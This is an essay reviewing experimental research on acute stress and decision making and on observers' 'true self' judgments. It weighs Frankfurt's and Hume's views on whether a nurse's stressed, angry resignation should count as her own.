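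The body responds to such treatment in two stages. It quickly releases adrenaline and noradrenaline, and then a slower chain of glands releases the hormone cortisol, which peaks about 20 to 30 minutes after the stressor. Researchers measure cortisol in saliva, usually by having volunteers chew swabs at several points during the session. Not everyone reacts. Zwosta, Karcz and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control*, counted a rise of at least 1.5 nanomoles per litre as a response. By that standard, 51 of 63 stressed volunteers responded, as did 7 of 65 in the control group.

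Some laboratories use pain instead, having volunteers hold a hand in ice-cold water. All these procedures are brief and safe, and the volunteers are mostly healthy students. None reproduces the combined stress and exhaustion of a sixteen-hour shift, or the two days after a bombing.

### Money now or money later

Delay discounting means valuing a reward less the later it comes. To measure it, researchers offer a choice such as €20 now or €40 in a month, and vary the amounts until the person has no preference between the two. They often fit the answers to a curve:

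SV = A / (1 + kD)

SV is what the later reward is worth to the person now, A is its amount, D is the delay, and k is how steeply the person discounts. If k is 0.1 per day, €40 in thirty days is worth 40 / (1 + 3), or €10, today.

Haushofer and colleagues expected stress to make men less willing to wait for money immediately afterwards, and more willing later. They paid out one of each man's choices for real. The earliest payment was always the next day, so that nobody would choose early money just to save a trip back to the university. Immediately after the test, the stressed men valued 40 francs in a year's time at about 24.50 francs the next day, on average, and the unstressed men valued it at about 23. The stressed men were slightly more patient, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Men who chose twenty minutes later showed no effect either.

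Other experiments had different results, including one with 278 people in Kenya in which stress did increase early choices. An earlier meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) also found a moderate-to-large link between stress and impatience. But many of the studies it pooled only asked people how stressful their lives were, and people with more stressful lives may also differ from others in income and education, which affect patience.

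Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues (2024), in *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*, pooled only experiments that induced stress and had a control condition. Across 11 studies and 1,097 people, stress shifted choices towards earlier rewards by 0.18 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.57 towards earlier rewards to 0.20 towards later ones, which is wide enough to include a moderate effect. Much of that width came from one Chinese study with an unusually large result. Without it, the estimate fell to 0.03 and the interval narrowed to between 0.17 towards earlier rewards and 0.11 towards later ones.

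An average near zero can hide opposite effects in different people. In one of the pooled studies, stress made people who generally found life unstressful less patient and those who found it stressful more patient. The experiments also differ from the nurse's case because the stress was unrelated to the choice. Volunteers made decisions about sums of money just after a job interview, while the nurse was deciding whether to leave the place that was causing her stress. Forbes and colleagues suggest that effects could be stronger when the stressor and the decision are related, but they found no studies that tested this.

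### Risk

The evidence on risk is more mixed. *Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions* (Dreyer, Stephen and colleagues, 2022) summarizes a 2016 meta-analysis by Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand, which pooled 32 studies of stress and decisions with 1,829 people. Stress increased risk-taking in tasks where taking risks loses money overall (d = 0.26), but made almost no difference in other tasks (d = 0.01). Stress might make people worse at working out which risks are bad, without making them like risk more.

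Parslow and Rose (2022), in *Stress and risk*, took this distinction between mistakes and preferences seriously. They listed 16 earlier experiments, some of which found more risk-taking under stress, some less, and some no change. In their own experiment, people worked down a list of choices between two coin tosses, one of which became steadily more attractive. Someone who knows what she wants should switch to it once and stay there. If she switches back, she has made a mistake, but a researcher who only counts her safe choices will record it as caution. Stress that only makes people careless could therefore appear to change their preferences.

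After allowing for such errors, Parslow and Rose found no overall change in risk preferences among 194 people. They registered their plan in advance and used a larger sample than almost any earlier study. The study could still have missed an effect as small as the one in the 2016 meta-analysis, although a further statistical analysis favoured no change.

Studies of timing also conflict. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Stress Drains Decision-Making Over Time* describes a 2017 experiment in which people were less cautious immediately after stress and became more cautious over the next hour. *Making decisions immediately post-stress* reports that people chose the risky option less often immediately after stress. Stressed people in the 2017 experiment also paid less attention to what their gambles cost someone else, which matters more to a legislature than how people bet their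 own money.

Cortisol doesn't explain the disagreement either. In *Unpacking the link between hormonal fluctuations and risk-taking*, Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2025) pooled 66 results from 3,933 people and found no association between cortisol and risk-taking (g = −0.04, in standard deviations, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.09). Stress involves more than cortisol, so it may still affect risk-taking, but we can't safely infer from a high cortisol reading that somebody has become reckless. Dreyer and colleagues tested 80 students and found that those with large cortisol rises gambled more safely than the unstressed students.

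### Habit

An action is goal-directed if the person does it to get a result, and habitual if a familiar cue triggers it whether or not she still wants the result. In 2009 and 2010, Lars Schwabe and Oliver Wolf reported that stress shifts people from goal-directed to habitual action. Their volunteers learned which symbols on a screen were likely to bring a sip of chocolate milk or orange juice. They then ate chocolate pudding or oranges until they were full, and chose between the symbols again. Stressed volunteers kept choosing the symbol for the flavour they had just eaten their fill of.

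Smeets, Ashton and colleagues (2023), in *Does stress consistently favor habits over goal-directed behaviors?*, repeated both experiments with Schwabe's help and larger samples of 80 and 95 people, and found no shift toward habit under stress. But their unstressed volunteers cut back on both flavours, not just the unwanted one, perhaps because eating to fullness had made both drinks less appealing. If the control group shows no goal-directed behaviour, the experiment cannot test whether stress reduces it.

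Zwosta and colleagues used a different task with 129 people. Volunteers first learned which key produced which colour, and later spent nearly 800 trials earning points, or avoiding losses, by pressing a particular key for each picture. Then the points stopped counting, and the volunteers had to produce a given colour again. They made more mistakes when the practised key was the wrong one, which showed that they had formed habits, but stress did not make those habits stronger. The results were about five times more likely if stress had no effect than if it had one.

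The one recent attempt to pool such experiments, a master's thesis by Steiner, did however find a medium-sized shift towards habit (r = −0.43) across seven results from six studies. This was an exploratory part of a broader analysis, and its search ended before Zwosta and colleagues published. Steiner also noted that many studies of stress and learning did not fully report non-significant results, which makes those results harder to include. With so few studies, the missing results could change the estimate considerably. Stress may still promote habit in some people, such as those with limited working memory, but the evidence no longer supports the claim that it generally does.

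There is better evidence that stress affects the capacities people use to deliberate. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (2016), another meta-analysis, found that stress impaired working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, and cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch between ways of thinking. Someone who can keep fewer considerations in mind may miss one that matters to her. The nurse may have cared about her patients as much as ever that night but not thought of them.

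### Moral dilemmas

Starcke, Ludwig and Brand (2012), in *Anticipatory stress interferes with utilitarian moral judgment*, told half of their student volunteers that they would soon have to give a speech about their own intellectual abilities to two psychologists. These students never gave the speech, but their heart rates rose from about 77 to 95 beats a minute. All the students then read 20 dilemmas, such as whether to push one person in front of a runaway trolley to save five. The experimenters called a choice utilitarian if it sacrificed one or a few people to save more.

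The stressed students made that choice 42% of the time and the others 50%, a difference of fewer than two dilemmas out of 20. The estimate is rough because the analysis included only 49 students. An earlier experiment by Farid Youssef and colleagues, using the Trier test, found a similar drop, but only in dilemmas where the person deciding harms the victim directly.

The stressed students in Starcke and colleagues' study also took longer to answer, about 7.1 seconds instead of 5.3, so their answers were not snap judgements. They gave fewer utilitarian answers, but this does not show that stress made their moral judgement worse. Many psychologists associate utilitarian answers with controlled reasoning and refusals with emotion, but a person can also refuse to push a stranger off a bridge on principle and defend the refusal calmly.

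### The hot-cold empathy gap

The economist George Loewenstein asked how well people in one state can predict what they will want in another. He called states such as hunger, pain, anger, fear and craving "hot" because they push people towards particular actions, and he called a state "cold" when a person feels none of these strongly. Loewenstein argued that people in either state misjudge the other, an error he called the hot-cold empathy gap.

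A calm person tends to underestimate how much a hot state, such as anger, will change what she wants. A well-rested nurse may sincerely promise never to shout at a manager, because she cannot feel how angry she will be after sixteen hours at work. Someone in a hot state also tends to underestimate how much it is influencing her, so she expects to go on wanting what she wants now. As the nurse drops her badge, she may be certain that she will never want to come back.

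In a 1998 study, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose snacks that they would receive a week later. Workers who were hungry when they chose picked more unhealthy snacks, even for a time of day when they would probably not be hungry. Workers who had recently eaten made the opposite mistake and chose too few unhealthy snacks for a time when they would probably be hungry.

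Loewenstein thought the gap also affects how people remember their past states. By seven in the morning the nurse may no longer remember how strong her anger was or how good her reasons seemed. She then cannot explain her resignation, and people naturally say "That wasn't me" about acts they cannot explain. But she might be just as unable to explain it if the anger had been entirely her own.

The states that Loewenstein described make people want particular things. Hunger makes them want food, and pain makes them want relief. An unpleasant interview has no such connection with a choice between two sums of money, which may be why it affects that choice so little.

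### Anaesthesia during labour

In 1984 the psychologist Jay Christensen-Szalanski published *Discount Functions and the Measurement of Patients' Values*, a small study of women's preferences about anaesthesia during childbirth. He asked the women how they weighed avoiding pain against avoiding anaesthesia, first about a month before the birth, then at several stages of labour, and again about a month afterwards. Before labour and early in it, they tended to prefer to avoid anaesthesia. In active labour, when the pain was much worse, their preference shifted towards pain relief. A month after the birth, it had shifted back.

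Christensen-Szalanski explained the reversal by delay discounting. Suppose, with invented figures, that relief is worth 60 to a woman at the moment of labour, and that having avoided anaesthesia is worth 100 to her but only from ten days later. If k is 0.1 per day, the formula gives these values:

| Days until labour | Relief from pain | Having avoided anaesthesia |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 / 4 = 15 | 100 / 5 = 20 |
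| 5 | 60 / 1.5 = 40 | 100 / 2.5 = 40 |
| 0 | 60 / 1 = 60 | 100 / 2 = 50 |

A month before labour, a woman prefers to avoid anaesthesia. During labour she prefers relief, although neither her discount rate nor the worth of either outcome has changed. Her preference could change simply because relief is close enough, without her being in a special state of mind.

Loewenstein pointed out that discounting has trouble explaining when the women changed their minds. On the invented figures, the woman would change her preference five days before labour begins. Other figures would move the date, but discounting alone gives her no reason to hold out through the first contractions and then give way. Most of the women who changed their minds were already well into labour. Loewenstein concluded that the pain itself had changed what they wanted, and that they had not foreseen how much it would. Women who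 had given birth before also reversed their preferences, so having been through the pain had not taught them to predict its effect.

The preference during labour looks like the exception partly because of when Christensen-Szalanski asked. The women wanted to avoid anaesthesia both before and after, but if he had asked every twenty minutes through active labour and only once on either side, most of the answers would have favoured relief. Writing the earlier preference into a birth plan, or into an advance directive about later medical care, does not make it better informed.

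The calm answers also agree with each other partly because the women were not in pain either time, and so were poor judges of how bad the pain of labour is. A woman in labour knows exactly how bad it is, but she may find it hard to imagine caring, a month later, that she accepted an injection.

Christensen-Szalanski also asked the women about pain and anaesthesia, not about which of their desires they wanted to be moved by. Suppose two women ask for an epidural at the same point in labour. One has decided that her birth plan was naive and is glad to be acting on her wish for relief. The other is dismayed to hear herself ask, and wants her resolve to prevail even as she gives in. On Frankfurt's account, only the first identifies with the desire that moves her, yet a record of their preferences would not distinguish the two. A researcher could also ask about their second-order volitions, but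 those might change during labour and change back afterwards. The researcher would then know which desire each woman wanted to be moved by at each time, but would still need an argument for treating her answer at one of those times as authoritative.

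## How observers judge impulsive and quick decisions

Observers seldom ask about second-order volitions when they judge someone's decision. The nurse's sister agreed that it wasn't really her without asking which desire the nurse had wanted to be moved by. She may have assumed an answer or judged by something else. Psychologists have tried to find out which of these observers do, mostly by asking people to read very short stories about strangers and rate them.

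### Uncontrollable anger and uncontrollable sympathy

Pizarro, Uhlmann and Salovey (2003), in *Asymmetry in Judgments of Moral Blame and Praise*, treated Frankfurt's hierarchy as a possible theory of how ordinary people blame and praise. They began by noting that people, and sometimes courts, blame someone less if a strong emotion drove her to do wrong, because she seems not to have been in control. People rarely give someone less credit when emotion drives her to be generous, although the same reasoning would apply.

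In the first experiment, 189 Yale students each read three stories. In one, a man pays $50 towards an elderly woman's groceries. In its counterpart, a man walks out on a $50 restaurant bill. Some students read that the characters acted on well-reasoned beliefs, and others read that they acted on an overwhelming urge. The students blamed impulsive wrongdoers less than deliberate ones (p < .001), but praised impulsive and deliberate benefactors about equally.

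Pizarro and colleagues suspected that the students were inferring second-order desires. Most people would rather not have violent impulses and are glad to have kind ones. An observer who assumes this will see a man overcome by anger as something like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, and a man overcome by sympathy as something like the willing one.

To test this, they gave 47 students a new set of stories. In one, Jack smashes the window of a car parked too close to his. In another, he gives a homeless man his only jacket in freezing weather. Some stories added that the character acted on an uncontrollable impulse that he would rather not have had. Students praised a character less if he wished he had not had his good impulse, and they blamed a wrongdoer even less if he wished he had not had his bad one. But a wrongdoer who wishes this may simply sound sorry, and people tend to judge those who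 are sorry less harshly.

In the third experiment, Pizarro and colleagues avoided this problem by asking 37 students to rate, from 1 to 9, how much they assumed each character wanted to have his impulse. The average was 6.8 for good acts and 4.8 for impulsive bad ones. Once the researchers adjusted for these ratings, the difference between the patterns of blame and praise was no longer significant.

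The average rating of 4.8 supports their explanation less than it first seems to. The midpoint of the scale, 5, meant "neither", so on average the students did not think that an angry man rejected his anger. They only did not assume that he welcomed it, and an observer could judge a wanton the same way. One of the three questions used for the rating also asked how much the man really wanted to do what he did, which sounds more like a question about a first-order desire. All participants in the three experiments were students at the same American university.

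Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, repeated the experiment online with 327 adults. Blame again fell when the act was impulsive, and praise did not fall significantly. But the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant (p = .08), so the repetition supports the original finding only weakly.

Other explanations don't involve second-order desires. Guglielmo and Malle (2019), in *Asymmetric morality*, found that people distinguish more finely between thoughts, desires and intentions when they blame than when they praise. *Which Matters More* (2025) connects this carelessness about praise with its low risk. A false accusation can lose the accuser a friend or provoke retaliation, while false praise seems to harm nobody. On this view, because little depends on the answer, people don't ask whether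 Jack could control his sympathy. That doesn't explain why students reduced their praise when they learned that someone had rejected his good impulse. But people may well use such a fact when a story includes it and still never look for it themselves.

### Three seconds or three days

A person can decide quickly and still be in control. In *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2012) told 119 students and local residents in Berkeley about Justin and Nate, who each find a wallet full of cash in a car park. Justin decides quickly, and Nate decides only after long deliberation. Participants thought worse of Justin's character than of Nate's when both men kept the money, and better of it when both handed the wallet in.

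In the second experiment, 553 students read about Pamela, a mother struggling to support two children. Her wealthy employer offers to triple her salary if she lets him adopt her son, and she already suspects his interest in the boy. She takes either three seconds or three days to answer. The students judged her much more harshly if she accepted in three seconds than if she took three days. They admired a quick refusal slightly more than a slow one, though that difference may have been due to chance (p = .09).

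Critcher and colleagues compare a decision to a tug-of-war, which ends quickly only if one side is much stronger. Readers took Pamela's speed as a sign that she was certain, and her certainty as a sign that one motive had met little resistance. They rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly she wanted more money and how strongly she wanted to protect her children. On average, they rated her desire for money 1.68 points higher than her desire to protect them if she accepted after three days, and 3.32 points higher if she accepted after three seconds.

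In an experiment published in 2000 by Philip Tetlock and others, readers thought worse of a hospital director the longer he took to choose between paying for a child's operation and buying equipment, whatever he decided. But when Critcher and colleagues repeated the experiment with two versions of the story, readers both times judged the director more harshly for letting the child die if he had decided quickly, so the earlier result was probably a fluke.

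Jack also acted quickly when he smashed a window in a rage, but readers blamed him less because his uncontrollable anger need not reflect anything he cares about. Pamela had no such anger rushing her and could have taken longer, so readers infer that she saw little to think about. Critcher and colleagues checked whether readers were mistaking speed for loss of control by asking how calm each character had been. Readers thought that Justin, who decided quickly, was calmer than Nate, and that Pamela was about equally calm whether she took seconds or days. The results held after adjusting for these ratings. Another difference between the two sets of experiments is that Pizarro and colleagues asked mainly about the act, while Critcher and colleagues asked about the person's character.

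Readers in the speed experiments paid attention to something Frankfurt also thought important, whether a decision is wholehearted. The certainty questions, about how conflicted each character felt and how many reservations he or she had, came close to measuring this.

The nurse resigned quickly and in anger. Her sister may excuse her because of the anger, while the manager may notice that she didn't hesitate and conclude that she was never very attached to the ward. Neither inference is reliable. Critcher and colleagues point out that someone may decide quickly because she hasn't understood what is at stake. Stress doesn't always speed people up, either. The students whom Starcke and colleagues put under stress took longer over their moral dilemmas. It also remains open how observers judge people who have to decide quickly, like the assembly two nights after the bomb. They may make allowances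 for the pressure, or they may think that an unguarded answer is the most revealing kind.

### What observers place in the true self

Psychologists use "true self" to mean who people believe someone is deep down. They can study this belief without assuming that anyone has such a self. Newman and colleagues proposed that people see whatever they themselves consider morally good as part of a person's true self, and that this explains the difference between blame and praise better than second-order desires do. When they repeated the experiment on impulsive acts, they asked how much each act reflected the man's true self and how much he had wanted to have the impulse. All averages below are on scales from 1 to 9.

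| Act | Blame or praise | Reflected his true self | He wanted the impulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, deliberate | 7.93 | 7.11 | 6.18 |
| Bad, impulsive | 7.24 | 6.11 | 4.81 |
| Good, deliberate | 6.96 | 7.18 | 6.76 |
| Good, impulsive | 6.66 | 7.14 | 5.53 |

Readers thought that the impulsive men had wanted their impulses less, but this drop was nearly as large for good acts (1.23 points) as for bad ones (1.37), so it can't explain why people reduced blame and not praise. The true-self ratings fit that pattern better, since they fell by a full point for bad acts and hardly at all for good ones. But even an impulsive bad act scored 6.11, above the midpoint, so on average readers thought that the act reflected the man's true self to some extent.

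Another of their experiments bears on the suspicion that readers find the real Huckleberry Finn in his impulse because the impulse was good. Fifty-four students read about a man called Jim. In one version, Jim believes in racial equality but sometimes feels a pull towards discrimination and acts on it. In the other, he believes he should favour his own race but sometimes feels a pull towards equality and acts on that. In both versions he wishes he could stop feeling the pull, so by Frankfurt's test he doesn't identify with it. The students were still more inclined to say that Jim valued equality than that he valued discrimination, and more inclined to attribute the pull towards equality to his true self. They rated his feelings and conscious beliefs similarly in the two versions, so they don't seem to have understood these differently.

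Observers who agree about what a person feels and believes can still disagree about which part is his true self, because they approve of different things. Newman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Newman, Paul Bloom and Knobe about a man whose feelings conflict with his considered belief. In one version, he feels distaste for people who have gay sex but concludes on reflection that homosexuality is acceptable. In the other, he wants to sleep with men but concludes on reflection that this is wrong. Liberals tended to count the tolerant belief, but not the disapproving one, as part of his true self, and conservatives did the reverse.

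Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two other experiments from that earlier paper with 803 American adults, following a plan that reviewers had approved in advance. Participants read about people whose behaviour changed, and thought that changes for the better reflected the true self more than changes for the worse. The effect was smaller than in the original but still large (partial eta squared, a measure of how much variation an effect explains, was 0.20 instead of 0.39). Participants also gave higher true-self ratings to changes that suited their own politics, and this effect was much larger than in the original (0.35 instead of 0.04). Lee and Feldman add that earlier research found the belief in a good true self in different cultures, and even among people with a low opinion of humanity.

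Chambers (2025) judged the replication a success in the editorial assessment *Successfully replicating positive evaluations of our "true selves"*. One reviewer pointed out that participants had stated their politics before rating the stories and might have tried to make their ratings consistent. The reviewer doubted that this explained such solid effects, though it may have enlarged the political effect. Lee and Feldman left out the experiment on the man in conflict with himself because it touched on religion. His case is the closest to the nurse's, but their replication doesn't directly support what Newman, Bloom and Knobe found about him.

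### Endorsement against approval

Frankfurt built his account on addicts, so research on how people see addiction allows an unusually direct comparison with it. *Addiction, Identity, Morality* (Earp, Skorburg and colleagues, 2019) reports six studies with 3,620 people in the United States. Participants in the first study thought that a man called Jim had changed more as a person if he became addicted than if he recovered. That difference disappeared in the second study, and it shrank by more than half when Earp and colleagues repeated the first study exactly.

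The results were more consistent when the stories made clear that taking the drug, or giving it up, had made someone morally better or worse. In the fourth study, which used five different characters, participants rated from 0 to 100 how far each character had moved from their true self. The average was 81 for characters who started taking a recreational drug and became worse people, and 27 for those who stopped and became better people.

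The sixth study tested Frankfurt's idea against the belief that the true self is good. In its scenario, Jim takes a medicine that makes him a better or worse person, and he either wanted that change beforehand or didn't. The 636 participants placed him an average of 55 points from his true self if he became good and 81 if he became bad. They placed him 59 points away if he had wanted the change and 74 if he hadn't.

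Endorsement therefore mattered, much as we would expect from Frankfurt's account, but the moral direction of the change had about three times as large an effect. The two effects roughly added together. These averages imply that people would place a Jim who wanted to turn bad, and did, about 12 points further from his true self than a Jim who turned good against his wishes, whereas Frankfurt would put them in the opposite order.

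This was a loose test of Frankfurt's account, because Jim formed his wish before the drug changed him, while Frankfurt asked what a person wants when acting. The results also depended on the question. When Earp and colleagues asked whether Jim was still the same person, endorsement and moral direction had similar, small effects.

### Whether "that wasn't really her" describes the nurse

The nurse's sister loves her and thinks resigning was a mistake. If the sister judges as these participants did, she may say that the person who resigned wasn't really the nurse, even if the nurse had wholeheartedly endorsed her own anger.

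Suppose the same exhausted nurse had burst into tears when the manager spoke to her, promised to work every weekend until the ward was fully staffed, and phoned at seven the next morning to take it back. She would have been just as tired, emotional and sorry. But her sister might well say that the promise was exactly like her, because she would do anything for her patients. A union representative who thinks nurses should stop covering for missing colleagues might say that the resignation was really her and the promise wasn't. The sister and the representative disagree about what a good nurse would do, though they may agree about the nurse's state of mind.

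Newman and colleagues predict that people treat nations the same way, taking a country's good qualities to show what it is really about. They didn't test this. If they are right, a member who says that the country was not itself when the assembly passed the detention law may mean little more than that the law was bad.

In these experiments, observers' approval distorted their picture of a person's psychology, but they still responded to facts about the person. They praised a man less if he had rejected his own good impulse, placed Jim closer to his true self if he had wanted to change, and used the speed of a decision as a clue to inner conflict. Biased judgments can still be informative, just as bathroom scales that always read two kilos too high still show who is heavier.

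The bias may also be a reasonable assumption about most people. Petrova (2026), in *Women globally place higher importance on moral identity than men*, reports that people worldwide consider morality part of who they are. The article appears to be based on *Who Cares More About Having Moral Traits?* (2026), which covers 67 countries. If most people want to be good, most of those who shout at a colleague probably wish they hadn't been moved by temper. But somebody who cares about being good can still endorse her anger, especially if she thinks walking out is the decent thing to do.

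An assumption can be right about most people and still be uninformative about any one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that of every hundred nurses who resign in a fury, eighty want some other desire to move them even as they resign, and twenty fully back their anger. An observer who says "that wasn't really her" about every nurse is right eighty times. But because she says it about all of them, her judgment doesn't help a manager tell which kind of nurse has resigned. If the manager relies on it, the other twenty will be treated as if their decisions weren't fully their own.

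The sister may judge better than the participants did, because she knows more about the nurse than they could learn from a paragraph about a stranger. Perhaps the nurse told her in the spring that she was ashamed of keeping quiet about the staffing, or that she dreaded losing her temper at work. People who know so little about a character have to rely on general assumptions, so the experiments may exaggerate how much approval matters between people who know each other well. The experiments may also understate it, because the sister has a stake in thinking well of the nurse, while the online participants were rating strangers for 25 or 50 cents.

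Alternatively, the sister may not have meant to describe the nurse's psychology. Earp and colleagues compare the idea of a person's identity with that of a scientist. Someone with a science degree and a list of publications is a scientist in one sense, but people may deny that she is a *true* scientist if she ignores evidence. Similarly, the sister may mean that shouting at the manager fell short of what is best and most central in the nurse. If so, she isn't mistaken about what the nurse wanted that night, but her remark also gives the manager no reason to think that the nurse wanted anything other than to leave.

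## Whether a decision made under stress should be set aside

The sister's remark gives the manager no reason to tear up the resignation. Someone could try to supply a reason with this argument:

1. The nurse decided to resign under stress.
2. The stress made her act on a desire that, on reflection, she does not want to be moved by.
3. A decision has a person's authority only if it accords with what she wants on reflection.
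4. So the resignation lacks her authority, and the manager should set it aside.

Setting a decision aside means treating it as not fully the person's own because of the state in which she made it. The argument concludes that the manager should not treat the nurse's resignation as settled, which is a claim about the decision's authority. But the nurse's attitude to her own anger bears most directly on attribution, meaning whether the act expressed who she is. The argument doesn't address blame, so the manager could accept all of it and still expect an apology.

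### What "on reflection" means

Stress alone is weak evidence that a decision should be set aside. People under stress call ambulances, leave violent partners and consent to emergency surgery, and hardly anyone would set those decisions aside. The argument therefore depends on how the stress affected the decision. Laboratory stress changes most choices only slightly on average, so the manager can't assume that a rested nurse would have stayed. The manager would need to know something about this nurse, for example that she had answered the same question about a late chart politely at the start of the shift.

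Even if she would have stayed when rested, the anger may still have been hers. In *Free will and the desire for suicide in mental illness*, Zürcher (2022) considers a much graver case, asking whether a wish to die can be autonomous if a mental illness caused it. He argues as a compatibilist that if a desire can be free even when its causes made it inevitable, an illness that only makes the desire more likely cannot rule out freedom just by being a cause. He accepts that illness can make someone incompetent to decide by damaging their understanding or reasoning, but he thinks assessors have to establish this separately. He thinks they should ask whether the desire expresses what the person fundamentally cares about.

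A reader can doubt Zürcher's conclusion about assisted suicide and still accept this step. The nurse would have stayed if she had been rested, whether exhaustion created her anger or only revealed it.

A more serious difficulty is that "on reflection" can refer to the moment of the decision or to some time afterwards. If the nurse was appalled to hear herself shouting as she dropped the badge, she did not want to be moved by her anger even then, and the second premise is true. But usually the only evidence is what the person wants afterwards. If the nurse fully backed her anger at night and regretted it at seven, she rejects the desire now but did not reject it when she acted.

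The third premise is implausible on either reading. If a decision had authority only when the person still wanted it later, once she was calm, a landlord could not safely let a flat, because the tenant might change his mind the next week. It is also unclear how much later the test should apply, since the nurse may want her job back at seven but no longer want it by noon, when she remembers why she left.

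A decision can have authority even if the person does not want, at the time, to be moved by the desire she acts on. The nurse's colleague may have resigned out of a sense of duty that she resents, but the hospital can still accept her resignation and advertise her post. Nobody there could know her second-order volitions. She would also be worse off if people treated her decisions as provisional until she was wholehearted about them, because people who are torn still need to be able to resign, marry and sell their houses.

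A weaker premise is more believable. If a person may be acting on a desire that she rejects, others have some reason to check before they rely on her decision. That reason is strong when checking is easy and the decision is hard to reverse. It supports asking the nurse again in the morning, but if she still wants to leave, it does not support telling her that her real self wants to stay.

### Hume on hasty acts

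David Hume had a related explanation of why people make allowances for haste. He thought that blame depends on a causal connection between an act and something in the person. An act is over quickly, so unless it came from a lasting feature of someone's character, there is nothing in her to blame. Falkenstein, in *Hume, Enquiry VIII*, describes the chapter containing this explanation as an application of Hume's theory of causation to free will.

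Hume observed that people blame hasty acts less than deliberate ones. His reason was that a hasty temper, though always present in a person, "operates only by intervals, and infects not the whole character". He explained repentance in a similar way. An act counts against someone because it is proof of a bad principle in her mind, and if she truly reforms, it is no longer proof of what she is like.

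Hume thought people deserve less blame for hasty acts because those acts reveal less about them. He still counted a hasty temper as part of the person, so he reduced the blame without removing it. His claim was about responsibility, and he did not suggest that haste cancels what someone has done. A man who smashes a window in a temper may deserve less blame than a man who planned it for a week, but he owes just as much for the glass.

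Hume's generalization that people are blamed less for hasty acts than for deliberate ones has exceptions. In experiments on quick decisions, readers judged a mother more harshly when she agreed in three seconds to give up her son, because they took her speed as a sign that she had no reservations. To many readers, Huckleberry Finn's hasty lie to protect Jim seems to show more of his character than his considered plan to turn Jim in.

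The supervisor in *Omar* reportedly resigned three times, and his case shows that how much someone is to blame for an outburst is a separate question from whether a decision made during it should stand. By Hume's reasoning, a temper that breaks out so often affects more of his character, so he deserves more blame for the third outburst than he would for a single one. But he had twice said he was leaving and then stayed, which may have been a reason to doubt that he meant to leave the third time.

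Repetition also matters to blame because it can make a lapse foreseeable. Greenspan, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, recalls repeatedly resolving to give up smoking and then giving in when the pressure to concentrate on a paper became too great. By Greenspan's account, the pressure made the reasons against smoking seem smaller, rather than overpowering someone who saw them clearly. In Frankfurt's terms, Greenspan smoked without free will, because the desire to abstain lost. But Greenspan accepts blame for giving in. Smoking under pressure was still voluntary, and someone who has been through the struggle often enough can see it coming, like a driver who was sober enough earlier in the evening to leave the car at home. Similarly, a nurse who has shouted at managers after three previous double shifts has a weaker excuse for doing it again than one who had no idea that she could.

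### Frankfurt on coercion

Some people who want to set aside a decision made under stress compare stress to coercion. Frankfurt's *Coercion and moral responsibility* (1973) opens with a case that helps in assessing this comparison. A prisoner confesses because the police threaten to beat him. A court may refuse to hear the confession, but the accomplices he betrayed may think he should have taken the beating, and Frankfurt allowed that they may be right. If they are, the prisoner is to blame for confessing even though the confession has no authority in court. Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* likewise lists two effects of coercion, which are that it makes consent invalid and that it removes or reduces blame for wrongdoing.

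Frankfurt was mainly interested in when coercion removes responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his requirement that a coercive threat arouse a desire to avoid the penalty so powerful that it will move the victim to comply whether or not he wants to or thinks it reasonable. A man who hands over his wallet because that is obviously better than a beating does not meet this requirement. He submitted for a good reason, and the decision is still his. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for a university ethics course, gives Frankfurt's contrasting example of someone with a pathological terror of bees. He may see that a sting would be better than doing what the threatener demands, but comply anyway because he can't control his terror.

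For Frankfurt, a person is coerced only if he cannot resist a desire and would also prefer not to be moved by it. He concluded that even an offer can be coercive. Suppose a man would rather be famous than obscure, but hates being driven by that preference. If someone offers to make him famous and he cannot bring himself to refuse, the offer has coerced him. Another man who was happy to be driven by his love of fame could find the same offer just as irresistible and accept it without being coerced.

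Few other philosophers accept that coercion requires an overpowered will, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. *Claiming responsibility for actions under duress* argues instead that a threat succeeds only if the victim takes part by deliberating about it. *Autonomy, Duress, and Coercion* (2003) discusses Irving Thalberg's objection to hierarchical accounts. Someone being robbed at gunpoint usually wants to act on her fear, because she wants to live, so a hierarchical account seems to make her a willing participant in the robbery.

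Frankfurt could reply that the robbery victim is responsible for handing over the money but has done nothing wrong. This answers Thalberg about blame, but it does not explain why the robber must return the money. He must return it because of what he did, however calm and wholehearted his victim was. Similarly, in contract law, a person who signs because of an improper threat can generally escape the agreement even if signing was sensible.

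Lawmakers also tend to avoid asking whether a desire was irresistible. The encyclopedia entry *Excuse* explains that, under the American Model Penal Code, duress excuses a crime if a person "of reasonable firmness" could not have resisted the threat. The man who is terrified of bees would probably fail this test, although he is Frankfurt's clearest case of coercion. Jurors applying the test have to decide how much firmness people can fairly demand of one another.

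The paper comes closest to discussing stress when Frankfurt compares two avalanches. In one case, a man at a fork in the road takes the right-hand path because someone threatens to start an avalanche on the left. In the other, he takes it because he sees that a natural avalanche will fall on the left. If his desire to live moves him irresistibly both times, Frankfurt saw no reason to call him less free in one case than in the other. On this view, the man's responsibility depends on how the desire moves him, regardless of whether the pressure comes from a person or from nature.

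This is Frankfurt's best support for excusing a decision made under stress, because stress, like the natural avalanche, usually involves no threat from another person. If exhaustion gave the nurse an irresistible desire to leave, and she wanted not to be moved by it, she was no more responsible for resigning than a coerced person would be. Both conditions had to hold when she resigned. Her anger probably wasn't irresistible, since a kind word might have kept her on the ward, and if she wanted to be moved by it, the second condition wasn't met either.

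The source of a person's fear can affect whether a decision made under it should stand. If a man on the hillside uses the threat of an avalanche to make a traveller sign over his farm, the traveller can have the farm back. But if the traveller sells it to an innocent neighbour because he is frightened of natural avalanches, the sale normally stands, since the neighbour did nothing wrong and may already have sold his own house. So even if the nurse were completely excused, it would not follow that the manager had to take her back.

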